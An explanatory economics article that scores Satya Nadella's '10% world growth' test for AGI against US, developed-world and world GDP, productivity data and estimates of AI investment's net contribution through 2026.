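# Economic growth since 2025 measured against Satya Nadella's 10% test for AGI

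## What did Nadella say, and what would count as passing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Researchers and companies have never agreed on a threshold for it, so there is no common standard for judging a laboratory's announcement that AGI has arrived or is close. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed an economic standard. He dismissed the AGI milestones that AI companies award themselves and said that the real benchmark is the world growing at 10%.

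Nadella's test is appealing because statistical agencies publish growth figures on a fixed calendar, under rules that AI companies don't write, and 10% growth would be easy to notice when the world usually grows about 3%. But he described the test in conversation, not as a formal definition. In a single answer, he named three growth rates, briefly mentioned inflation, and attached a condition about where the growth has to come from, but he set no deadline.

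### The exchange

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long conversations about AI and history, interviewed Nadella. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel began with Microsoft's AI revenue, which the company had recently reported as $13 billion a year. At its current growth rate, that would reach $130 billion in about four years. Patel asked what Nadella expected to do with all that intelligence, and whether he wouldn't need AGI to sell so much of it.

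Nadella said that if intelligence is about to become abundant, "the first thing we have to observe is GDP growth", rather than revenue. (GDP, gross domestic product, is the value of the goods and services an economy produces.) He put the developed world's growth at 2%, which he took to be zero after inflation, and said that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should produce growth to match. He gave his targets as "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%." He added a condition, "It can't just be supply-side", and said the big winners would be the wider range of industries that use AI, with technology companies doing fine as a result. He then said the lines that people remember, calling a company's claim to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", meaning that it games a test without getting better at what the test was supposed to measure,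 and adding, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

Patel calculated on the spot that 10% growth in a $100 trillion world economy is an extra $10 trillion in a year. Microsoft's hypothetical $130 billion would be little more than 1% of that, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from outside Microsoft's sales. Patel concluded that Microsoft ought to be spending $800 billion on computing instead of $80 billion. Nadella resisted, and his reply is the best guide to what he meant by "supply-side". He meant building computing capacity in the hope that customers will come, not tax cuts, the usual sense of the phrase in American politics. He said Microsoft had taken that risk, but that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that he watched the revenue from customers running AI models as a check on his own enthusiasm. Whether growth from building data centers can meet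 this condition is a separate dispute.

Nadella may not have been defining AGI at all. Later in the conversation, Patel argued that 10% growth would need something like AGI, since tens of trillions of dollars is close to the world's total wages, which he put at around $60 trillion. Nadella answered that a stable democracy needs labor to keep earning a return. Asked at the end whether AGI is a real thing, he objected to the definitions because cognitive labor changes as tools take over parts of it, so what counts as "all cognitive labor" keeps changing. He seems to have offered growth more to replace arguments about AGI than to settle them. Later interviewers have treated the 10% as his AGI threshold anyway, and he has not corrected them.

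### Which growth?

Nominal GDP adds up output at current prices, so inflation raises it even if output doesn't grow. American statistical agencies call it current-dollar GDP. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. When both rates are small, nominal growth is roughly real growth plus inflation.

Nadella, who had said he was not an economist, made a mistake in his aside when he subtracted inflation from the 2% growth that economists usually quote for rich countries. That figure is already adjusted for inflation, so he counted inflation twice. With inflation near 2%, unadjusted growth would be about 4%. The mistake does little harm to his argument, but it hints at how he understood the other numbers. If he thinks of headline growth rates as unadjusted, then 7% for the developed world and 5% "inflation-adjusted" could be the same target before and after subtracting 2% inflation. The 10%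 might be unadjusted too, which would be consistent with the transcript.

The nominal version is useless as a test, though, because a country with 10% inflation and no real growth would pass every year. US nominal GDP grew by more than 10% in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Around six points of that were real growth, as the economy reopened after the pandemic, and most of the rest was inflation. Nominal growth also passed 10% in several years of the 1970s.

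Real growth can also mislead if it is measured over too short a period. US GDP releases lead with the annualized rate, which compounds one quarter's growth as if it continued for a full year. If output rises by a fraction g in a quarter, the annualized rate is (1 + g)^4 − 1, so a quarterly rise of only 2.4% gives an annualized rate of about 10%. In the third quarter of 2020, US real GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30% because it had collapsed the quarter before, but it was still lower than a year earlier. Four-quarter growth, which compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, is steadier and fits Nadella's test better.

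Even a full year of growth may not be long enough for the test. Advanced economies as a group grew by more than 5% in 2021, after shrinking by roughly 4% in 2020, according to the International Monetary Fund. That exceeds Nadella's lower marker, with no significant help from AI. He did not say how long the growth should last, but a sensible version of the test would require it to continue after the economy has returned to its earlier trend, so that a rebound alone could not pass.

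Single countries are poor evidence too. China averaged close to 10% real growth for three decades by catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. Irish real GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Nadella spoke of "the world" and "the developed world", so the test is best applied to each group as a whole. Adjusting world output for local prices, instead of converting it at market exchange rates, gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to grow faster, and so yields a somewhat higher growth rate. The difference is usually a fraction of a percentage point, too small to decide a 10% test.

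These are the readings that the text supports, with the nominal one included because people may reach for it:

| Whose growth | Real or nominal | How high | From what source | Use as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Real (implied) | 10% | Productivity across the industries that use AI | The main benchmark |
| Unclear: the world or the developed world | Unclear | 7% | The same | Too loose to score alone |
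| The developed world | Real (stated) | 5% | The same | The lower marker |
| Any economy | Nominal | 10% | Inflation alone is enough | None |

The column on sources needs separate measures because GDP alone doesn't show whether an economy is using AI well or merely building a lot of it. Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. GDP growth roughly equals growth in hours worked plus growth in labor productivity. Hours in rich countries grow by well under 1% a year, so the 5% marker implies productivity growth of more than 4% a year, sustained for years.

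Labor productivity can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity is the part of growth left over once economists have accounted for both labor and capital:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labor's share of income × growth in labor)

If a firm doubles its servers and gets a little more done per hour, labor productivity rises, but total factor productivity may not. Total factor productivity is therefore closer to what Nadella was asking for, but it is far from a clean measure of AI's effect because it also includes measurement errors, changes in how hard firms run their existing equipment, and every other improvement in how people work. When AI's benefit comes from more and better chips, the formula counts much of it as capital's contribution.

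### How high is 10%?

At a constant growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is a little over 7 years at 10%, about 14 at 5% and about 35 at 2%. An economy growing at 10% becomes about 28 times as large in the time one growing at 2% takes to double. A child born into an economy growing at 10% would see more material change before leaving school than most people in rich countries now see in a working life.

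Nadella called 10% growth "Industrial Revolution type of growth", but Britain grew much more slowly than that during the Industrial Revolution. The standard estimates, by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, put British growth below 1% a year in the 1760s and 1770s, between 1% and 1.5% in the 1780s and 1790s, and about 2% from 1801 to 1831. It reached around 2.5% in the middle of the nineteenth century. Taken literally, Nadella's phrase describes growth that the developed world already has. The period was extraordinary because growth continued for generations, after centuries in which output per person had barely risen.

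Nadella's comparison with the Industrial Revolution holds up much better as a claim about the acceleration of growth than as a claim about its level. Britain's growth rate roughly tripled between the 1760s and the 1820s. Tripling the world's current rate of about 3% gives 9%, and tripling the rich countries' 2% gives 6%, both fairly close to his numbers. Nothing in the interview suggests that he worked them out this way.

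Growth of 10% would be unprecedented for the world as a whole. In the World Bank's annual figures, which begin in the 1960s, the best years were a few during the long postwar boom and the rebound of 2021, when growth reached between 6% and 7%. Even the loose 7% would be a record. The other main marker, 5% for the developed world, would be less unusual, since Western Europe and Japan grew at that pace or faster for much of the 1950s and 1960s while they rebuilt and adopted American methods.

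### What he has said since

For more than a year, Nadella continued to tie AI's success to economic growth without repeating the 10% figure. *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet*, the venture capital firm Madrona's write-up of a talk he gave in March 2025, reports him saying that AI's success should be measured by global economic growth. In November 2025 he spoke again to Patel, who was joined by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. In that interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he gave a timetable rather than a growth rate. He said the Industrial Revolution produced growth only after about 70 years of diffusion, because firms had to change how they worked before they benefited from the machines, and that this time the process might take 20 or 25 years. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that points to the 2040s, which makes it awkward to use the benchmark to judge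 AI in 2026. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, he similarly told Microsoft investors that AI's spread and its effect on GDP were in the "beginning phases".

In June 2026, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton asked Nadella about the 10% figure at a live recording of their New York Times podcast, Hard Fork (2026). They said the economy did not look close to 10% and asked how he saw the statement now. Nadella stood by it and turned it into a conditional forecast. Companies pay for AI by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. If the cost of the last token a business buys matches the value the business gets from it, he said, then "10% is definitely going to happen." He said "token maxing", running up usage for its own sake, would not produce 10%, and admitted that he does it too. Earlier in the conversation, he warned that impressive models in an economy growing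 at 2% were "not going to end well".

That is bolder than the original remark and harder to defend. A well-run firm buys any input, including electricity and office space, until the last unit is worth what it costs. This rules out waste but doesn't imply any particular growth rate. To get from there to 10%, he would also have to argue that the amount of work worth handing to AI at a given price is enormous, which he did not do.

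His statements after June were broader again. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, when asked on CNN in July 2026 whether AI is a bubble, he said its productivity gains must turn into growth that is "economy-wide in terms of GDP growth", or things would not end well. This is the supply-side condition from 2025 without a threshold. In November he told reporters that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes the Verge report of this remark at length. The remark is narrower than the headline, since Nadella applied the label to a question of political economy about how a society organizes itself around AGI and what becomes of firms and elections if one model absorbs everybody's expertise. He called getting the technology to spread broadly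 through the economy the most important problem, and he gave no growth rate.

Nadella has never taken the 10% back, and he defended it when reminded of it. The 5% for the developed world did not come up in the second Patel interview or at Hard Fork, although it is easier to check than the 10% and is the only figure he explicitly adjusted for inflation. His emphasis has meanwhile moved toward cost and adoption. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a December 2026 essay in which Nadella treats AI as already capable enough for much office work and tells firms to ask how much intelligence a task is worth before they choose a model.

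## How fast have the United States and other developed economies grown since 2025?

US real GDP grew by 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is less than half of the 5% Nadella named for the developed world, and most other large rich economies have grown more slowly than the United States. World growth has been a little above 3%. Revisions to GDP figures are sometimes large, but not large enough to close these gaps. Productivity is harder to interpret, because US output per hour has grown faster since 2023 and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

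### US growth by quarter

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which compiles the US national accounts, revises the past five years each fall as fuller source data come in. Its update of September 30, 2026 changed every quarter of 2025. The rates after that update are:

| Quarter | Real GDP, annualized rate | Growth within the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Q2 2025 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
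| Q3 2025 | about 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3% | 1.1% |

Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts the revised 2025 growth rates for Axios. The 3.9% rate for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, a St. Louis Federal Reserve data series that lists how much GDP has grown since the same quarter a year earlier, in 2017 prices. That yearly gain was $523 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and, on the first estimate, $498 billion in the third. GDP grew by about $204 billion within the third quarter of 2026. Since the yearly gain still fell by $25 billion, GDP must have grown by about $229 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 3.9% annualized.

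The same series implies growth of roughly 2.4% for all of 2025, assuming the update barely changed the figures for growth in mid-2024. In March 2026, Quartz reported growth of 2.1% for 2025, based on the older data, compared with 2.8% for 2024.

US growth varied from quarter to quarter in 2025 for reasons that have little to do with AI. Importers rushed goods into the country ahead of new tariffs, which lowered measured growth in the first quarter and raised it in the second. A 43-day government shutdown weakened growth in the fourth.

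Before September, the rates for the four quarters of 2025 in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (A191RL1Q225SBEA)* were −0.6%, 3.8%, 4.4% and 0.5%. The September update changed the first quarter from a small contraction to a standstill and lowered growth in the third. These changes nearly cancel over the year, leaving growth at 2.0%. The upward revisions to the first half of 2026 were larger. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) revised second-quarter growth from 1.5% to 2.2%, mainly because of higher figures for investment, consumer spending and government spending.

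By contrast, every revision lowered the growth estimate for the last quarter of 2025. The archive of releases on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) page lists successive estimates of 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.5%, and the figure is now 0.2%. A first estimate can therefore be wrong by around a percentage point in either direction, which matters for any argument about AI that relies on a single quarter.

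### One fast quarter is not a fast year

The third quarter of 2026 was the fastest in three years, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), and 4.3% looks close to Nadella's 5%. But output rose by only about 1.1% in those three months. Compounding the last four annualized rates, and taking the fourth root because each describes only a quarter of the year, gives the growth over the full year:

(1.002 × 1.025 × 1.022 × 1.043)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

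The nearly flat last quarter of 2025 pulls down four-quarter growth, but it will soon drop out of the calculation. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites a nowcast (an estimate from the monthly data already available) of 2.9% for the fourth quarter of 2026. At that rate, four-quarter growth would rise to about 3.0%, even though the economy would have slowed. This is slightly below the average since 1947, which James Hamilton puts at 3.1% in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth over the four quarters of 2026 would reach 5% only if the economy grew at an annualized rate of about 11% in the last quarter.

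The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that nominal GDP grew at an annualized 6.2% in the third quarter. That is nearer to 10%, but only because it includes price increases. The one inflation-adjusted figure above 5% in the release is the 5.8% growth in final sales to private domestic purchasers, meaning consumer spending plus private fixed investment. This can't stand in for GDP because it measures what American households and firms bought, including imports, rather than what the country produced.

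The strong quarter is probably genuine. Gross domestic income, which measures the economy by adding up wages, profits and other income, grew at 4.4%, almost the same as GDP. It is less clear how long the pace can last. Using the first estimate, Hamilton attributed most of the pickup from the second quarter to inventories, which are goods that firms have produced but not yet sold.

### Productivity

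US labor productivity rose at an annualized 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported from the official release of November 5. In manufacturing it rose by only 0.3%. The four-quarter figure is 2.1%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. ("Nonfarm business" leaves out farms, government, households and nonprofits, whose productivity is hard to measure or very volatile.)

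These productivity figures are first estimates, made when GDP growth for the quarter was put at 3.4%. If hours worked stay as first reported, the later revision to 4.3% would raise productivity growth by about one percentage point at an annualized rate and about a quarter of a point over four quarters.

Even 2.4% would be well below the productivity growth of more than 4% that Nadella's lower marker requires. It would also be fairly ordinary for the United States. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1% a year, the same as the average since 1947. Recent growth looks like a boom mainly in comparison with 2007 to 2019, when productivity grew by only 1.5% a year.

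Total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by capital and labor, has grown more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimated in March that it rose by 0.8% in 2025. Output rose by 2.6%, capital by 2.7% and labor, adjusted for workers' education and experience, by 1.1%. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows labor productivity rising by 2.2% in the same year. By a rough calculation from the official inputs, most of that gain came from more capital per hour (about 0.9 points) and a more educated or experienced workforce (about 0.4), while total factor productivity contributed about 0.8. These figures do not add up to 2.2 because of rounding. The March estimate predates the September update, which raised output growth for 2025, so 0.8% may be a little low.

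### Does AI explain the pickup?

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case that AI is raising US productivity, in the Financial Times in February 2026. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 by about 400,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, and he calculated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

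Brynjolfsson's explanation was the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major new technology first spend years retraining people and reorganizing work. This is costly and adds little that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity dips before it climbs. Brynjolfsson thought the United States had started to climb, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a new trend.

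Data published soon afterward weakened his case. Fourth-quarter growth was first reported as 1.4%, and each revision lowered it. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints the official release, reports that productivity rose 2.1% in 2025, not 2.7%. The September update probably reverses some of this. Still, the evidence for a turning point depended heavily on one quarter's GDP figure, which hadn't been published yet.

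Single-quarter productivity figures have caused similar problems. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked a 4.9% annualized jump to heavy business investment in AI, but productivity had risen 1.9% from a year earlier.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI explains the acceleration in productivity. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and measures growth of 2.7% a year from then to the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT had been public for only about a month when 2023 began, so AI can hardly have started the acceleration, although it may have helped sustain it. Starting in 2023 also overstates the trend, because productivity fell by 1.6% in 2022, when firms hired quickly into a slowing economy. Annual growth in the FRED data averages 2.5% for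 2023 to 2025, but 1.6% for 2021 to 2025. It peaked at 3.0% in 2024 and slowed in 2025, when far more people were using AI at work.

Weak hiring could also explain the 4.9% jump, which came "despite a slowing labor market" (Treasury & Risk, 2026). If a company keeps its sales steady and stops replacing people who leave, its output per hour rises for a while, whether it stopped because of AI, high interest rates or uncertainty about tariffs. AI could be why firms are hiring less, but most executives don't report that. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

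Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, raises a different doubt. Investment in software, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses as a proxy for AI adoption, grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024. Hiring Lab accepts that this may be raising labor productivity, but points out that total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, so the extra software has brought no obvious gain in overall efficiency. A defender of the J-curve could fairly reply that the early, costly part of the curve would look like this. But if a bad year fits the theory as well as a good one, one year of data can't do much to test it.

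In November 2025, the St. Louis Federal Reserve published the most useful estimate of AI's share of growth, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They surveyed working-age Americans about how much time generative AI saved them at work, which came to 1.6% of all hours worked, and used a standard model of production to convert that time into output. They estimated that AI had raised labor productivity by up to 1.3% in total since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or a little under half a point a year. That would be around a fifth of recent productivity growth.

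The St. Louis estimate depends on workers judging their time savings correctly and using the saved time to produce more, so it seems high. But it predates the AI agents of 2026, which can take on much longer tasks, so the current contribution could be larger. AI probably already adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual US productivity growth. Its contribution would have to be four or five times the St. Louis estimate to lift productivity growth above 4%.

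### Other developed economies

In its outlooks from the first half of 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated world growth at about 3.3% in 2025 and forecast a little over 3% for 2026. It put growth in advanced economies between 1.5% and 2% in both years. The OECD's December 2025 forecasts for world growth were slightly lower, at 3.2% for 2025 and 2.9% for 2026.

Statistics offices' early estimates of 2025 growth were about 1.5% for the euro area, 1.3% for the United Kingdom and a little over 1% for Japan. The United States produces roughly two fifths of the advanced economies' output, so with US growth at 2.3%, the others together would need to grow by nearly 7% to bring the group to 5%. Small changes to the 2026 forecast therefore wouldn't bring the group to 5%.

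Productivity hasn't grown fast enough to meet the test either. Employment in the euro area grew in 2025, which left growth in output per worker below 1%. British figures are less reliable than usual because fewer people have been answering the official labor force survey. But output grew by only about 1% in Britain and Japan, so for productivity to have grown by 4%, hours worked would have had to fall by nearly 3%, and they didn't fall by anything close to that.

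### Taiwan and Ireland

The IMF classes Taiwan and Ireland as advanced economies. Both grew much faster than 5% in 2025, but in very different ways.

Taiwan's statistics office put growth in 2025 at about 8.7%. In the fourth quarter, output was more than 12% higher than a year earlier, which exceeded the 10% that Nadella named for the world. AI is the main reason, because Taiwanese companies make most of the world's advanced chips and assemble many of the servers that go into data centers. Taiwan's goods exports rose by about 35% in dollar terms, while household consumption grew far more slowly.

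Taiwan's growth is real production, but it comes from selling AI equipment rather than from using AI across many industries, which was Nadella's condition. It also depends on foreign customers continuing to buy. Taiwan is the clearest evidence so far that AI can raise a whole economy's GDP, and it also illustrates why Nadella added the condition.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office reports that GDP grew by about 12% in 2025, which would pass any of the thresholds. Much of this growth came from multinational drug companies, which shipped large quantities of medicines and ingredients to the United States, partly to get ahead of tariffs. The office also publishes modified domestic demand, a measure of spending in Ireland that excludes much of the multinationals' investment in aircraft and intellectual property. It grew less than half as fast as GDP, and AI had little to do with the growth of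 either.

Ireland accounts for just under 4% of the euro area's GDP, but its 12% growth contributed over 0.4 percentage points of the area's 1.5% growth. Without Ireland, the euro area grew by about 1.1%. Taiwan's boom also added around 0.2 percentage points to growth in the advanced economies as a group.

### Scoring each reading of the test

Nadella set no deadline, so these are the results so far. The US row is an extra check, because he never proposed the test for one country.

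| Reading | Growth so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World, 10% real | About 3.3% in 2025, a little over 3% forecast for 2026 | Missed by more than 6 points |
| World or developed world, 7% | World about 3.3%, advanced economies under 2% | Missed on either reading |
| Developed world, 5% real | Between 1.5% and 2% in 2025 and in forecasts for 2026 | Missed by at least 3 points |
| United States alone, 5% real | 2.3% over four quarters | Missed by 2.7 points |
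| Growth from wide use of AI | US labor productivity up 2.1% over four quarters, total factor productivity up 0.8% in 2025 | Far below the 4% or more that the 5% marker needs |
| Any economy, 10% nominal | United States 6.2%, annualized; Turkey far above 10% because of inflation | Says nothing about AI |

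## How much US growth came from AI investment, and does it count?

US GDP grew 2.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computing equipment and software, the usual proxy for AI investment, contributed about one percentage point of that, before subtracting imported equipment. Estimates that subtract imports mostly fall between zero and three quarters of a point, depending on the period and on what each economist counts as AI. Even that contribution may not satisfy Nadella, who said that growth "can't just be supply-side".

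### How spending adds up to growth

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Investment covers buildings, equipment, software, research and changes in inventories. Consumers, companies and governments buy some things made abroad, so statisticians subtract imports to count only what the country produced.

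Suppose an American cloud company buys a $100 server, and $70 of the price pays for imported hardware. Investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70 and GDP rises by the $30 difference. That $30 is the value added in the US, such as installation and the seller's margin. Without the purchase, there would be no investment or imports to count, and GDP would be $30 lower. News reports often call imports a drag on growth, which wrongly suggests that buying the server shrank the economy.

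A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If a category makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25%, it adds about one percentage point. A category therefore adds to growth only when spending on it rises. If technology companies spent the same record sum on data centers two years in a row, that spending would add nothing to growth in the second year.

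### Furman's 92%

The best-known estimate comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who posted it on X on September 27, 2025. He calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but made up 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, and that without it the economy would have grown at an annualized rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, 2025).

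These numbers are consistent, since first-half growth then stood at 1.6%, and 8% of that is about 0.1%. But the 92% looks too high, even on the data he had. At the time, FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* showed that this equipment and software had added 7.55 points to growth in private fixed investment in the first quarter and 4.51 in the second. Private fixed investment is roughly 17.5% of GDP, so the contribution to GDP growth was about 1.3 points in the first quarter and 0.8 in the second. The average is a little under 1.1 points, or two thirds of the 1.6% growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), cites a similar estimate of 70% from the investment bank Evercore ISI.

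Furman probably divided one change in inflation-adjusted dollars by another. Official inflation-adjusted figures use 2017 as their base year, and their components don't add up to the total in later years. Because computing power has become cheaper relative to most other things since 2017, dividing this way gives it too much weight.

The September 2026 revision lowers the share again. FRED now lists the two contributions to investment growth as 7.52 and 5.45 points, and first-half GDP growth is about 2.0%.

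| Calculation | First-half 2025 growth | Points from equipment and software | Share of growth | Growth without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, September 2025 | 1.6% | about 1.5 | 92% | 0.1% |
| Official contributions, same data | 1.6% | about 1.1 | 66% | 0.5% |
| Official contributions, revised data | 2.0% | about 1.1 | 56% | 0.9% |

The revision barely changed the contribution. The share fell by ten points mainly because the revision added 0.4 points to a small total. In the first quarter of 2025, equipment and software contributed 1.3 points to growth of 0.1%, a share of about 1,300%. The earlier estimate showed GDP shrinking that quarter, so the share was negative. A share above 100% means that everything else combined subtracted from growth. Percentage points are a better guide than shares when growth is close to zero.

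Other early estimates were lower. In August 2025, when first-half growth still stood at 1.1%, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate from the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI-related spending had added half a percentage point.

Furman also warned against reading his figure as a forecast of what would have happened without AI. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other sectors would have grown more. He guessed, "in very rough terms", that this extra growth might have offset about half of what the AI boom added.

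There is some evidence for this crowding out. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, found that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to early 2026. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points to shortages. He cites reports of businesses unable to find construction workers, and notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annualized 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after usually falling for a long time. But tariffs and high interest rates also discouraged other investment, so the decline can't all be attributed to AI.

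### Subtracting the imports

Goldman Sachs subtracts imports, which Furman's calculation does not, and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, Gizmodo reports. Futurism quotes him explaining that most AI equipment comes from abroad, so imports offset the gain in investment.

An official series supports him on hardware. "Final sales of computers", in FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*, counts computers sold in the United States plus exports minus imports. Its contribution ranged from −0.31 to 0.37 percentage points between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and averaged about 0.1. These figures predate the September revision. Before subtracting imports, computer investment contributed between 0.34 and 0.48 points in each of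 the first three quarters of 2025, according to FRED.

Carpinelli and colleagues used the same broad category as Furman, then subtracted technology imports. That cut the first-quarter contribution from more than one point to almost 0.3. They found 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average contribution at around 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%.

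*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve Board, uses a different stand-in for AI investment. It adds up spending on software, data center construction, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. It scales down the subtraction because some of those imports are laptops for households. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that this spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, imports subtracted 0.45 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.73.

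A swing that large in three months is partly due to timing. When a server arrives in December and goes into a data center in February, imports and inventories rise in December, then fixed investment rises and inventories fall in February. An estimate that counts fixed investment and imports but leaves out inventories will be too low in the quarter when the server arrives and too high in the quarter when it is installed. Averages over a year are therefore more reliable.

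| Estimate | Stand-in for AI investment | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, via Gizmodo | AI investment spending | 2025 | Not given | "Basically zero" |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Information processing equipment and software | First three quarters of 2025 | Above 1 point in Q1 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Software, data centers, power facilities, computers | Q4 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
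| Soto and colleagues | The same | Q1 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Computers and software | Year to Q2 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth, or about 0.75 points |

Knightley lowers his own result to "around a third" of growth because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. In *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the St. Louis Federal Reserve use a broader measure that includes research and development. Gizmodo reports their result as 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025. That seems too high for a quarter in which equipment and software contributed about 0.4 points to growth of 3.9%. The figure would fit the first three quarters of the year combined much better.

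Much of the disagreement is about how much software to count as AI. Software spending is roughly three times as large as spending on computers, and American firms write most of the software that American firms buy, so there are few imports to subtract. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute 4.5 points of investment growth in the second quarter of 2025 to technology, 3.3 of them from software. AI's net contribution is therefore respectable if all software counts as AI, but very small if only servers and chips count. Nobody knows how much of the software is AI, and a good deal of it must be products such as payroll systems that firms would have bought anyway.

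The import adjustment has errors in both directions. According to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, cited by Axios, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and computer hardware was only about half of those. Subtracting only computers therefore leaves out the other half, which includes networking gear, electrical equipment and cooling systems.

But some of the value in an imported server is American. Suppose $20 of the $70 pays Nvidia, a US company, for designing the chip. US production is then $50, but measured GDP rises by only $30 unless the design work also appears somewhere as an export. Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that the official figures miss some of this income. Goldman's earlier work found a large gap of this general kind. Fortune (2025) reported in September that the bank estimated AI had added $160 billion to the economy since 2022,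 about 0.3 points of growth a year, but could find only $45 billion of it in measured GDP. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes Goldman's estimate of zero for 2025 and puts the figure at 0.4 points as officially measured, or 0.6 after correcting for undercounting.

For 2025, a net contribution of around 0.3 points seems the best single guess. Zero and 0.6 are both defensible.

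### The third quarter of 2026

The pattern returned on a larger scale in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at a 4.3% rate. Wiseman reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) that, on the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annualized 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%. The revised FRED figures imply that the two together contributed about 1.4 points to GDP growth, the most in any quarter since the start of 2025.

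Imports offset nearly all of AI investment's contribution to growth. Analysts at Euler estimated that AI equipment from abroad subtracted about 1.5 points from US GDP growth in the third quarter, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Menzie Chinn also found, using the revised accounts, that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). In August he had called the net effect "a wash" for most earlier quarters too, but not for the second quarter of 2026.

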